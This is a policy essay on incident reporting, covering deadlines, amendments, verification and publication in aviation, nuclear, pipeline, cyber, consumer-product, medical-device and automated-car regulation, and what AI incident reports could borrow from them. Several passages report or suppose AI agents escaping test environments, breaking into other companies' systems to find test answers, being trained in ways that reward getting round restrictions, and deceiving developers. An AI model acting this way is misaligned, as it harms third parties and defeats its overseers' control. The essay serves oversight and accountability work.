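Asking follow-up questions is the easiest way for an authority to learn more than the form contains. In European aviation, an organisation that identifies a safety risk must send its preliminary analysis within 30 days of the first notification, and normally its final analysis within three months. Industry representatives told the Commission that both deadlines were too short. If an analysis does not arrive, the authority can ask for it. The authority's staff must also know enough to recognise a poor answer. Cruise was counting on officials to ask about the dragging, but they could not ask because they had not seen it.

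Comparing reports with other sources is much more powerful than checking the form alone, because it can reveal events that a company never reported. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics found unreported blowout preventer failures by checking drilling companies' weekly well reports. The well reports were especially useful because the companies had written them for another purpose and had less reason to leave the failures out.

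An audit examines a company's reporting as a whole, including incidents it decided not to report. Cruise's own review of its earlier filings led it to amend four other reports. In the consent order, NHTSA accepts Cruise's statement that this review was a reasonable, good-faith inquiry. The review was a sensible start, but Cruise was in effect auditing itself, and an outside auditor might have found more.

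Not every authority has the power to audit. In some EU countries, the body that receives aviation reports is an accident investigator, which often lacks the inspection and enforcement powers of a civil aviation authority. EASA also doesn't expect authorities to inspect organisations outside their normal oversight, such as ground handling companies and small airfields, so authorities can assess only the information these organisations send.

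A company that fails to respond to NHTSA's order on time, fully or truthfully can face a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the current rate, leaving a single report uncorrected for 31 days, as Cruise did with its first report, could cost a company about $864,000. A daily penalty encourages companies to correct omissions quickly. The state AI laws instead set a maximum for each violation, so a developer that has already missed the deadline may have less to gain by coming forward. The EU's aviation regulation lets each country set its own penalties, requiring only that they be effective, proportionate and dissuasive.

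The financial penalties probably mattered less to Cruise than losing its permit and halting its driverless service nationwide. California suspended the permit within about three weeks of the crash, while NHTSA's penalty took almost a year. An authority that can stop a company from operating has much more power over it than one that can only fine it.

### What it would take to check an AI report

AI authorities will probably receive far fewer reports than European aviation authorities do, but each report could take much longer to check. An official needs no special training to see that a car is dragging someone, but even Hugging Face's own experts could not tell from their log of the July 2026 attack which model was responsible.

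Sidhu and colleagues divide the evidence an authority would need into technical and organisational records. Technical records include what users asked for, what actions an agent took and how its task or permissions changed. Organisational records cover changes made after the system's release, its documented safeguards, and who had to approve decisions or escalate problems. Investigators need both. In OpenAI's case, the technical records could show that agents had reached the internet, but only organisational records could show which managers knew.

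The next table gives some statements that a developer might make in a report, and what an authority would need to test them.

| Statement in the report | Evidence available outside the company | Evidence only the developer is likely to have |
|---|---|---|
| The model entered these systems | The victims' logs | Logs of the agent's actions, which may reveal other victims |
| This version of the model was responsible | Usually little | Records of which model was running, and when |
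| We discovered the incident on this date | Emails to victims or other outsiders | Internal alerts and staff messages |
| The model did not deceive us | Very little | The model's reasoning, its actions and the monitoring records |
| A software flaw was the cause | The software maker's analysis | The test set-up, earlier alerts and access to the model |
| This has not happened before | Reports from other victims, employees who come forward | Searchable logs of earlier tests and uses |

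An outsider can establish a lot about the damage, but much less about the model or the company's decisions. This is a particular problem for California's item on models that deceive their developers, because the only direct evidence of such deception comes from the developer and the model.

Authorities can check a report against logs only if someone kept them. Sidhu and colleagues warn that the memory systems in current AI agents may not store enough to trace an incident, and that the company that deployed the system may not have access to some of what users type. Developers also have no standard set of records that they all keep, so the paper proposes monitoring guidelines and a template for reports. Without shared codes like aviation's, an authority would find it hard to tell whether two developers had reported the same kind of failure.

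Logs can also contain private conversations, medical details and business secrets. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns, even when companies replace names or combine records. An authority could reduce the problem by examining sensitive logs on the developer's premises and copying only what it needs. The developer would still have to preserve the full record in the meantime, because nobody knows at first which parts will matter.

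The staff would need several kinds of expertise. Security engineers could reconstruct an attack from logs, and machine learning researchers could run the same model in the same conditions to see whether it behaved as the company described. Models do not always respond the same way twice, so the company's account might still be true if the behaviour didn't recur. The authority would also need ordinary investigators to interview employees and compare their recollections with their messages from the time.

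Few authorities have both the staff and the legal powers to check reports. The EU's AI Office has the powers but may lack the experts, and SB 53's reporting section does not let Cal OES demand logs. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that California "trust but verify", with strong mechanisms for independently checking developers' safety claims. So far, the state's legislation on incident reports relies mainly on developers to report accurately.

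An authority without the staff to check reports could appoint outside experts, as long as they answered to the authority and not to the developer. They might be most useful for checking claims that something did not happen. If a company reports that it found no sign of concealment or no earlier incidents, the reliability of that claim depends on how well the company searched, so the experts would have to search the logs themselves and choose what to look for.

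## When must a report be amended or withdrawn?

Early reports are often wrong or incomplete, even when the company is honest and careful. Rules that set a short deadline should therefore also require the company to correct its report later.

Without a duty to amend reports, companies have a reason to write as little as possible. Suppose two AI developers each have 72 hours to report that an agent has broken into a customer's systems. One says only that the cause is unknown. The other gives its best guess, a badly configured server, and lists what it is still checking. If the guess is wrong, the more helpful developer has a mistake on file while the other has nothing to explain, so companies would soon learn to guess less. A duty to amend removes much of the advantage of saying little, because the company will have to fill in the details eventually.

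US nuclear and pipeline regulators ask for a quick telephone call with a few facts, then a fuller written report weeks later. They differ in what they require when the facts change after that.

### Nuclear plants: telephone first, explain later

The operator of a US nuclear plant must telephone the NRC's operations centre within one, four or eight hours of a listed event. The table gives examples from eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* (10 CFR 50.72).

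| Deadline | Events that require a call |
|---|---|
| One hour | The plant declares an emergency, or makes a permitted departure from its technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence) |
| Four hours | The plant begins a shutdown that its technical specifications require, or plans a news release about a safety event |
| Eight hours | The plant's main safety barriers are seriously degraded, or a radioactively contaminated person goes to an outside hospital |

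While the event continues, the operator must immediately report to the NRC any worsening of the plant's condition, the results of its assessments, whether its protective measures are working, and "information related to plant behavior that is not understood". The last requirement is unusual, because companies generally prefer to wait until they have an explanation. It would suit AI incidents well, since a developer may notice a model behaving strangely long before learning why.

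The NRC's January 2013 guidance on these rules describes a contractor who hurt his back while working in a contaminated area. Technicians could not check his back for radioactivity before he left for hospital, so the plant called the NRC straight away and treated him as potentially contaminated. The plant called again after finding contamination on his clothing but not on him. If it had waited to be sure, the NRC would have heard about the problem only after the hospital had dealt with it.

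Under eCFR's *Licensee event report system* (10 CFR 50.73), a nuclear plant's operator must submit the written report within 60 days of discovery. The 60 days start when a technician first sees the problem, even if an engineer doesn't review it until later. The report must contain a narrative that someone who knows nuclear plants, but not this particular one, could follow. It must also give the cause of each failure or human error, if known, the planned corrective action, and any similar events the operator knows of at the same plant.

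Many investigations can be finished within sixty days, but some take longer. Under NRC guidance, the operator should send a revised report if the written report is incomplete or contains significant technical errors. The regulation sets no deadline for revisions, but it lets the NRC make a written demand for specific further information about an unusually complex or significant event. NRC rules are stricter for some companies that hold nuclear material, which must keep sending follow-up information until they have supplied every required item.

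The guidance also limits what belongs in a revision. If a report mentioned that an engineering study was under way, the operator should revise it only if the results would significantly change a reader's understanding of the event or the planned repairs. An operator that discovers a similar failure months later must file a new report. Some operators had been adding such failures to the old report, which made two events look like one. An AI developer whose agents kept escaping from the same test environment could likewise report several escapes as one.

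### How a plant withdraws a notice

At 10:23 pm on 23 October 2009, the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania notified the NRC that three safety relief valves had not opened as they were set to. The plant later retracted the notice. The NRC kept the original entry, event number 45464, and added a line in capitals at the top saying that it had been retracted. *Valve malfunction called "event," then not called "event"*, by the local watchdog group TMIA, reproduces the entry and notes that the retraction doesn't mean the valves had worked, only that the NRC no longer classed the malfunction as an "event". If the malfunction had also required a written report, that report would have been due by 22 December.

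An operator retracts a notice by telephoning the operations centre again and explaining why the event was not reportable. The NRC sets no time limit, but it expects the call soon after engineers or managers finish their review. It also expects "sound, logical" reasons, and its guidance includes an example of inadequate ones.

Operators can meet a short deadline more easily if they can retract a notice later. Engineers often can't establish within eight hours whether a fault disabled a safety system. If an operator could never withdraw a notice, each false alarm would count against it permanently, and it would have a reason to wait until it was certain. However, an operator might retract a notice because the event is embarrassing. Keeping the original notice beside the retraction lets other people see what happened and question the decision.

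An operator cancels a written report to the NRC by letter. The NRC files the letter with the report but removes the report from its database of licensee event reports. An engineer who searched that database for valve failures would miss any that operators had reported and then cancelled, and a researcher could not use it to find out which plants cancel reports most often. It would be better to leave the report in the database with a clear label, as the NRC does with telephone notices.

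In August 2018 the nuclear industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, petitioned the NRC to stop requiring immediate notification of events that are not emergencies. The NRC agreed to consider the change in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021). According to the NRC, two members of the public suggested a compromise in which immediate notification would be required only for events that need no written report. That would remove some duplication, but the NRC might then receive no formal notice of a degraded safety barrier for up to 60 days. Its inspectors at the plant might well know sooner, although under current guidance discussing an event with an inspector does not count as reporting it.

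The regulation still required the calls in July 2026, when the NRC (2026) proposed its broadest rewrite of reactor licensing rules in decades. The announcement lists no change to event reporting.

### Pipelines: confirming as well as correcting

A US pipeline operator must telephone the National Response Center within one hour of "confirmed discovery" of a serious accident. eCFR's *Transportation of Natural and Other Gas by Pipeline* (49 CFR Part 191) defines this as the point when the operator can reasonably determine that a reportable event has occurred, even if only from a preliminary evaluation. For gas, reportable events include a release that kills or hospitalizes someone, causes at least $122,000 of damage, or unintentionally loses at least 3 million cubic feet of gas. eCFR's *Annual, Accident, and Safety-Related Condition Reporting* (Part 195) covers oil and other hazardous liquids,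 and requires operators to have a written procedure for estimating the size of a spill.

Within 48 hours of confirmed discovery, the operator must revise the facts it gave by telephone, as far as practicable, or confirm them if nothing has changed. The duty to confirm is a small but valuable addition to an ordinary duty to amend, because it requires the company to check its first report. If a company only has to report changes and sends nothing, the authority cannot tell whether the first report was right or nobody looked at it again.

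A written report follows within 30 days. After that, the duty to correct it depends on the type of pipeline.

| Pipeline | When the operator must send a supplemental report |
|---|---|
| Hazardous liquid | Within 30 days of receiving any change or addition |
| Gas transmission | As soon as practicable after obtaining additional related information |
| Gas distribution | "As deemed necessary" when it obtains additional relevant information |

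The wording for gas distribution is the weakest, since it appears to let the operator decide whether a supplement is necessary. This is odd, because distribution pipes bring gas to people's homes.

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) regulates these operators. In its instructions for gas transmission and gathering pipelines, PHMSA (2019) warns them not to save up corrections until they have "enough" for a supplemental report. Operators that don't send new information as soon as practicable can face a civil penalty. An operator can mark a report as final once it is reasonably certain that it will learn nothing more, but it must send a supplement if it later does learn more.

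PHMSA also prefers an estimate to a blank or the word "unknown", as long as the operator bases it on the best available information and replaces it later. This addresses the problem of thin reports, because operators can submit an estimate that everyone expects to change.

Suppose a gas transmission pipeline explodes on 1 June 2026, and the operator confirms this at noon. It must report the explosion by phone by 1 pm and revise or confirm its account by noon on 3 June. The written report is due by 1 July. The operator files it on 20 June and reports one person in hospital. If that person dies from their injuries on 25 June, the operator must send a supplement that changes the injury to a death. If they die on 10 July, the report stays as it is, because PHMSA counts a death only if it occurs within 30 days of the incident. The cut-off makes reports easier to compare but leaves later deaths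 out of the count.

A pipeline operator that finds an event was not reportable can email PHMSA to ask it to retract the operator's written report. The operator must identify the report and any related telephone notices, and briefly explain the request. PHMSA no longer asks operators to rescind telephone notices made in error. This saves work, but a count of accidents based on these notices would include some events that turned out not to be reportable.

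Companies that transport hazardous materials have a more specific duty. They must file a detailed report within 30 days, under eCFR's *Detailed hazardous materials incident reports*, and then update it for up to a year. J. J. Keller's *Am I required to update the information in the written report* (2023), a guide from a compliance publisher, lists changes that require an update, including a death, the discovery that the original report misidentified the material, and a change of $25,000 or more in the estimated losses and costs. A list like this leaves less room for argument about which new facts matter, but it may omit important ones. The one-year limit gives companies certainty about when the duty ends, but a cause discovered later may never be added to the report.

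### Cyber incidents: the act known as CIRCIA

The United States is about to apply a similar approach to cyberattacks on a much larger group of companies. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in sectors such as energy, health care and information technology to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. According to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), they must also send supplemental reports as needed when they have new information.

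These duties are not yet in force because they depend on a rule from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The agency proposed the rule in April 2024, then missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and a target of May 2026, as Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reported. It missed another target in September. It sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

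CISA has been deciding how much to ask for in the first report. At public meetings, some participants worried about sending the government details of their systems and unfixed weaknesses, which anyone who stole the reports could use to attack the companies. In *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026), the law firm Covington thinks CISA may shorten the list of required contents, partly because companies can add information in supplements.

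This seems sensible, because a company could warn CISA of an attack within 72 hours and describe the weakness once it had repaired it. But the shorter the first report, the more CISA will depend on the supplements, and it will need to follow up with companies that never send one. That could be a lot of work if the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, as one security executive told Infosecurity Magazine. CISA will at least have subpoena power. The proposed rule would also make companies keep records about a reported incident for two years, so the evidence for a late correction should still exist.

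CIRCIA requires the organisation that suffers an incident to report it. If an AI agent broke into a hospital, the hospital would have to report the break-in, but the agent's developer generally would not. The hospital could name the model in a supplement only if it found out which model was responsible.

### The securities rule: amending a public disclosure

Companies listed on US stock markets have a separate duty to tell investors about serious cyber incidents. According to Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates*, they must file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission within four days of determining that an incident is material. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which covers these disclosures, counts business days and requires the company to describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its material effects on the company. If the company does not yet have some of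 this information, it must say so in the filing and amend the filing within four business days of obtaining the information.

The securities rule therefore makes companies identify the gaps in their own reports. If a company says it has not yet determined its losses, readers know that an amendment may follow. The amendment is also public, so it can reach investors who relied on the original.

But the rule is meant to inform investors, and it does not specifically require companies to report the technical cause of an attack. A company that had already described the attack and its losses might not have to amend its filing when it discovered which software flaw let the attackers in. A duty to amend covers only what the original report had to contain or what the company chose to include.

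### A cause that emerges in week six

The three main designs for laws on amendment are to permit a company to amend its report, to require it to do so when it learns important new facts, and to require updates on fixed dates. The difference is clearest when the cause of an incident takes time to find.

Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 4 January 2027 that one of its agents has broken into another company's systems. It reports the break-in on 7 January and blames a software flaw. On Wednesday 10 February, in the sixth week, its engineers find that training had also contributed by rewarding the agent for getting round restrictions. Without the flaw, the agent would probably have looked for another way out. The table applies the timetables of existing schemes to this case.

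| Design | Timetable applied | When the authority learns the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Amendment permitted | California and New York | Whenever the developer chooses, or never |
| Amendment required on new facts | Hazardous liquid pipelines: 30 days after new information | By 12 March |
| Updates on fixed dates | EU Code of Practice: every four weeks until the incident is resolved | By 4 March |

If amendment is optional, the authority could continue to believe that a software flaw fully explained the incident. It might warn other developers about the flaw, and they might fix it without examining how they train their own agents.

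The other two designs produce similar results here, but they can fail in different ways. Fixed dates work only if they extend past the discovery of the cause. The ten-day update that NHTSA required from Cruise would have been due on 14 January, almost four weeks before the engineers in this example found the cause. The NRC's 60-day written report, due on 5 March, would have included it. If the engineers had found the cause in week ten, only a revised report would have included it.

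A duty to amend a report whenever new facts emerge, with a short deadline, could bring those facts to the authority within days, without the wait for a fixed date. But the authority cannot see when the duty has arisen. If engineers don't tell the people who write the reports, the company won't send an amendment, and nobody outside will notice that one is missing. This could easily happen at an AI company, as OpenAI's missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack suggest. A fixed date would at least make someone check with colleagues for new facts before filing.

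Companies can also dispute which facts are important enough to report. The NRC considered a similar problem in 1987, when it required plants to report any information with significant implications for public safety. It explained that a company could not escape this duty by never "finding" that information was significant, because its efforts to evaluate the information could show that it considered the information significant. Similarly, an AI developer that had assigned a team of engineers to a question for a month would struggle to claim that the answer was unimportant.

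It would probably be best to require developers to correct important errors within a few days of discovering them and, on set dates, to either update their reports or confirm that nothing has changed. Confirming an accurate report should take little time. The initial form would also need to include a question about the cause, even if developers usually answered that they didn't know yet. California's form has no such question, so a developer there could leave the cause out of its first report and have nothing to correct.

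### Keeping old versions and protecting honest corrections

Most readers need only the latest version of an amended report, so the NRC tells operators in its guidance to send a complete revised report, which replaces the old one in the computer file. A vertical line in the margin marks each changed passage but does not show the previous wording.

An investigator may need the earlier versions as well. The final version of Cruise's crash report, which mentioned the dragging, would have looked reasonably candid on its own. Investigators could see the offence only by comparing the earlier versions with what Cruise's staff had known when they filed them. An authority should therefore keep every version with its date, and ask the company to state what it changed and when it learned the new facts. This would also protect honest companies, which could show that they had corrected a mistake promptly.

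Even so, amending a report can be risky, because a correction is a written admission that an earlier statement was wrong. If a company expects a fine for the original error and outsiders are unlikely to discover it, its safest course may be to leave the error uncorrected. Fuller disclosure can also create problems. For example, OpenAI's account of the warnings it missed may help California's lawsuit against it, and other developers may decide to publish less as a result.

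PHMSA's instructions handle this fairly well because they threaten operators with penalties for failing to supplement a report. California's exception for good-faith statements protects an honest first guess but gives the developer no reason to replace it.

Complete immunity for corrected errors would go too far, since a company could file a false report and fix it only if someone noticed. Protection could depend on what the company's staff knew when they filed, and on whether the company came forward before the authority or a journalist raised the problem. Cruise would have failed the first test, because its staff already knew about the dragging. The developer in the week-six example would pass both if it sent its new explanation promptly.

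## What is published, when, and with what removed?

Anyone can see whether a company has amended its report on an automated-car crash, because NHTSA publishes numbered versions of each report. The public will not know if an AI developer amends a report to California, because state law exempts those reports from public records requests.

Authorities have roughly five options, listed here from the most open to the least.

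| What the public gets | Examples |
|---|---|
| Individual reports, nearly whole | US nuclear event notices; consumers' reports on SaferProducts.gov |
| Individual reports with parts removed | US medical device reports; automated-car crash reports |
| Summaries of cases | OpenAI's voluntary reports on misalignment |
| Totals | Statistics on blowout preventer failures; California's yearly AI summary, from 2027 |
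| Nothing | Serious incident reports under the EU AI Act, which no rule requires anyone to publish |

Several of these approaches can apply to the same industry at once. In US consumer product law, a parent's report about a dangerous cot goes online within weeks, while the manufacturer's report about the same cot may stay secret for years.

### Consumer products: warning the company first

The Consumer Product Safety Commission regulates most household goods in the United States, and companies must tell it about dangerous defects. Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act limits what the commission can then tell the public about a company that readers could identify. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Public disclosure of information*, sets out this procedure:

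1. At least 15 days before releasing information, the commission must notify the company where practicable, send it a summary and give it a chance to comment.
2. The commission must take reasonable steps to make sure that the information is accurate, that releasing it is fair in the circumstances, and that the release serves the purposes of the act.
3. If the company claims that a document is inaccurate and the commission disagrees, the commission must give at least five days' further notice.
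4. The company can ask a federal court to block the release, and the court may do so if the commission did not take the reasonable steps.

Suppose the commission tells a heater manufacturer on 1 June 2026 that it plans to release reports of fires. It can normally publish on 16 June. If the company objects on 15 June and the commission rejects the objection the next day, the date moves to 21 June. The company could then sue. The commission can ask for a fast ruling, which the court must give within 30 days, so a request on 19 June would bring a decision by 19 July. A lawsuit under section 6(b) does not automatically stop publication, but if the commission waited for the ruling, people could use the heater without a warning for seven weeks after the 1 June notice. This excludes the time the commission spent checking the reports before it wrote to the company.

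The commission can shorten the notice period by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it. It can skip the procedure if it has reasonable cause to believe that the product breaks a safety rule, or if it has gone to court over an imminently hazardous product. In 2008, Congress cut the two waiting periods from 30 days to 15 and from ten days to five.

The rule is stricter for the defect reports that companies file themselves, which are often the best-informed accounts of a defect but the ones the public is least likely to see. The commission cannot release one unless it has issued a formal complaint about the product, accepted a written settlement, obtained the company's agreement or published a health and safety finding. The exceptions for rule-breaking and imminently hazardous products also apply.

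Critics of section 6(b) often cite the Rock 'n Play, Fisher-Price's inclined sleeper for babies. On 5 April 2019 the commission and the company jointly warned parents about ten deaths. Three days later, journalists at a consumer magazine linked the sleeper to at least 32 deaths, using data that the commission had accidentally sent them with the product identified. Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million sleepers on 12 April. Consumer advocates blamed section 6(b) for the fact that parents kept buying the sleeper for years while reports of deaths accumulated in government files.

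The law probably doesn't explain all of that delay, since the commission could have published a health and safety finding or taken the company to court. But either step is a public accusation that the commission must be ready to defend, so a cautious agency will tend to negotiate instead. *Delay and Secrecy* (2019), by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that companies use section 6(b) to delay the release of safety information rather than to correct mistakes in it.

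Manufacturers' associations defend the rule by arguing that a false report can ruin a product and that companies report defects more readily when they know the commission will not publish their reports immediately. The first argument is fair because, although the act requires the commission to retract inaccurate information as prominently as it released it, some customers will remember only the accusation. The second is plausible but hard to test, because nobody can count the defects that companies would have concealed under a more open law.

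### SaferProducts.gov: publishing on a fixed date

In 2008 Congress also ordered the commission to build a public database of harm from consumer products, which opened in 2011 as SaferProducts.gov. The U.S. Code's *Publicly available consumer product safety information database* requires the database to include reports from consumers, government agencies, health care professionals, child service providers and public safety bodies. The list does not include manufacturers. Section 6(b) does not apply to the reports in the database.

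The commission sends each eligible report to the manufacturer, within five business days if practicable, and publishes it on the tenth business day after sending it. So a report normally appears about three weeks after the consumer files it. The manufacturer can add a comment, which the commission publishes with the report.

A manufacturer can also claim that a report is materially inaccurate, meaning that something in it is false or misleading enough to affect a reasonable consumer's decisions about the product. Naming the wrong manufacturer would count. Since Congress amended the law in 2011, such a claim can delay publication by up to five more days. If the commission hasn't decided by the deadline, it publishes the report anyway. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives the commission seven business days after finding an inaccuracy to correct the report, add to it or take it down.

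The main difference from section 6(b) is that the public can read a report on SaferProducts.gov while the two sides are still arguing, so the company gains little by prolonging the argument. Under section 6(b), the public usually has to wait until the argument is over.

Companies' objections are sometimes valid. In 2012 a federal judge stopped the commission from publishing a report that linked a company's product to a baby's death, finding the report materially inaccurate. The judge also let the company keep its name secret, but an appeals court unsealed the case in 2014. If reports are published on a fixed date, there must be a quick way to correct errors, especially since the people who file them usually cannot examine the product as its maker can.

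### Medical devices: publishing first, with a disclaimer

The FDA has long published individual reports about medical devices in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. Its rules require it to remove trade secrets and confidential commercial information, personal and medical details such as the serial numbers of implants, and the names of people who report voluntarily. The published reports identify the manufacturer and the device, but with few exceptions the FDA cannot name the hospital that filed a report.

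Unlike the consumer commission, the FDA can publish a report without establishing that it is accurate, and relies on a disclaimer instead. Under its rules, a report is not necessarily an admission that the device, the company or its employees caused or contributed to the harm. The FDA also warns readers that reports may be incomplete, inaccurate or unverified. A disclaimer takes little effort and lets the agency publish far more reports than it could investigate, but readers have to judge each report for themselves.

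MAUDE was also much less complete than it looked. From the late 1990s, the FDA let some manufacturers submit periodic summaries of problems it already knew well instead of individual reports. This was sensible, because another report of a familiar fault rarely adds much and still takes time to process. But the summaries did not go into MAUDE, and few doctors knew they existed.

In March 2019 the news service Kaiser Health News revealed that manufacturers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. For 2016, the public database (MAUDE) held 84 reports of surgical stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden one held nearly 10,000 malfunction reports. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have thought that failures were rare. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released its records, which covered about 5.7 million incidents since 1999.

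The FDA still accepts quarterly summaries for many device malfunctions, but not for deaths or serious injuries. Summarizing saves most of the same work, and it doesn't mislead anyone about the number of failures because the summaries are public and each gives the number of events it covers.

On 11 March 2026, the FDA launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform meant to cover all the products it regulates. The FDA listed MAUDE among the systems that AEMS would replace in May. *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)* (Chen, 2026), a trade guide published on 4 June, treats the change as complete.

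AEMS offers device records back to 1986, whereas MAUDE's public search covered only the last decade, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The FDA designed AEMS to publish data in "near real-time", and users can sort reports and generate charts. Morgan Lewis warns companies to expect more questions from consumers, advocacy groups and plaintiffs' lawyers, and more misreadings of the data.

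The platform also uses what the FDA describes as AI-based redaction tools. These could shorten the wait between filing and release, which matters when staff must read millions of narratives for patients' names. But a missed name could expose a patient immediately, so the FDA will still need people to check the redactions.

### Automated cars: what companies can black out

NHTSA publishes automated-vehicle crash data every month. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that it removes personal information, including the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number, and gives only the month and year of each crash. Companies can also ask it to keep three fields confidential:

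- the version of the automation system
- whether the car was within its "operational design domain", the conditions in which its maker designed the system to work
- the narrative of what happened.

If a company properly requests confidentiality, NHTSA keeps the information confidential until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request.

Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every narrative completely, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* gave the number of crashes, but nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could tell how many were the car's fault.

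In May, Tesla refiled its reports without the redactions. By then there were 17 crashes. In six, another road user hit the Tesla while it was stopped, and in another an SUV hit it while it was moving forward at 2 mph. In two more, a remote human operator took over because the car was stuck, then drove it into a metal fence in one case and a construction barricade in the other. Under automated control, Teslas also hit a chain, a trailer hitch and an electrical pole.

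The narratives helped Tesla by clearing its system of blame for many of the crashes, but they also embarrassed it by revealing a problem with remote operators that readers could not have learned from a count of 17. Regulators and rival companies would want to know about that problem because other companies use remote staff too.

Tesla still redacts nearly all its reports on Level 2 driver-assistance systems. It files about 85% of the industry's Level 2 reports, covering nearly 4,000 crashes, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

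Electrek's reporters have been working around the redactions by matching the remaining fields, such as city, month and time, to fatal crashes in the local news. In Clute, Texas, a driver died when his car left the road and hit a park pool. Police had mentioned a possible medical episode. Tesla's report recorded that a driver-assistance system was on and the car was travelling at 104 mph. Electrek notes that the system would not normally reach that speed on a residential street, so the driver may have been pressing the accelerator, or the recorded speed may be wrong. The report's narrative might explain what happened, but it is redacted.

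Without these three fields, researchers cannot check whether crashes became more or less common after a software update, whether drivers were using the system on roads it was not designed for, or what the car did just before impact. NHTSA can, because it has the full reports. It analysed 510 Tesla crashes from August 2022 to August 2023, relying mainly on the company's narratives and, for some crashes, on video and logs. The public had to wait for the agency's conclusions and could not repeat the analysis.

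Open narratives let outsiders study crashes by type, as Jang (2026) does in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*. Jang assembled 2,450 automated-driving crashes, used a language model to sort the narratives by crash type, and compared the crashes from 2021 to 2024 with crashes involving human drivers. Crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path made up less than half as large a share of driverless-car crashes as of human-driver crashes. The comparison did not require each company's mileage, so it could include companies that do not publish it.

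The study also found that companies' narratives are not neutral. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact implied that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the language model classified only seven of them that way from the narratives. Of 512 reports that named a police agency in a separate field, at least 237 did not mention police involvement in the narrative. Readers need both the narrative and the fixed fields, because each can contain information missing from the other.

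### Are crash narratives trade secrets?

Tesla argues that competitors could use the data to assess how well its hardware and software work, which could harm it financially, The Drive reported. US courts have partly accepted this argument. The Washington Post sued NHTSA for Tesla's records under the Freedom of Information Act, and a federal judge ruled that the narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But the judge was not persuaded that releasing the operational design domain data would cause such harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). In a separate case, another judge upheld NHTSA's decision to withhold information it had obtained from Tesla, according to the Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025).

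Those rulings apply a test written for business information in general, so they do not settle what a reporting scheme ought to publish. Tesla's competitors routinely release their narratives and still compete, which suggests that the harm from disclosure is modest. Tesla could reply that it has more to lose because far more of its customers use these systems. A rival with 4,000 narratives could learn a great deal about where the systems fail, but so could safety researchers.

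Consumer Reports (2026) proposed a reasonable compromise in comments to NHTSA. It accepts that some technical specifications deserve protection, but argues for a heavy presumption of openness about the details of crashes on public roads. In a June letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators asked NHTSA why it let Tesla redact so much when the agency's chief counsel could apparently reject confidentiality claims.

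### What an AI incident report could leave out

Some details of AI incidents would be dangerous or unfair to publish. The reasons for withholding them differ, and some remain valid longer than others.

| Material | Why withhold it | What could still be published | When the rest could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses | Attackers could use them | That a flaw let an agent out, and what the agent did next | After a fix, once users have had time to install it |
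| Hazardous knowledge | It could help someone build a weapon | That the model gave dangerous help, and which safeguard failed, in general terms | Perhaps never |
| Personal data | It could expose users or victims | A paraphrase of the conversation | With the person's consent |
| Trade secrets | Rivals could copy valuable methods | The model, its behaviour and the harm | When the method is public or out of date |

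Security weaknesses usually justify delaying publication, but not permanent secrecy. OpenAI would have helped attackers if it had published the software weakness its agents exploited in July 2026 on the day it warned the software's maker. After a fix, the same details would help other companies check their own test environments. A report could therefore give a release date for each redaction, which the authority would extend only if someone showed that publishing the details would still be dangerous.

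Hazardous knowledge is harder to handle because nobody can issue a fix for it. If a model gives a user a working method for making a pathogen more infectious, the method will still be dangerous in ten years. The technique the user used to get around the model's safeguards may also work on other companies' models. Developers need to know about that technique, so the authority might send them a fuller version of the report and publish a shorter one.

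Removing names is often not enough to protect personal data. A long conversation with a chatbot may mention a person's job, town and illness, which together could identify them. A careful paraphrase of the conversation would protect the person better and usually give readers as much information about the model.

Trade secret claims need the closest scrutiny because the company decides what to claim, and the Tesla case shows that a company can claim an entire incident narrative as secret. AI developers have real secrets, such as training methods, but the name and version of a released model can hardly be one, since the developer advertises them. A developer has a slightly stronger case for withholding these details about an unreleased research prototype like the one involved in the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI disclosed that prototype's existence within days.

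An authority could avoid most of the problem by accepting confidentiality claims only for particular words or sentences and asking the company for a public substitute for the withheld text. For example, the published report could say that "the agent used a flaw in [software name withheld] to reach the internet, then searched another company's servers for the test answers", which tells readers what the agent did without revealing which software has the flaw.

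California's exemption is much broader because it covers whole reports. CalMatters reports that even the versions sent to the Legislature and governor may omit information that companies describe as trade secrets. Few companies report incidents voluntarily. A Stanford group that tracks openness in the industry found that only three of the 13 AI companies it studied do so regularly.

### Why totals say so little about a few companies

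Totals like those in California's yearly summary work well in European aviation, where most categories contain too many reports for any single airline to stand out, but they work badly when only a few companies file reports.

Imagine a year in which four developers report six incidents to the state.

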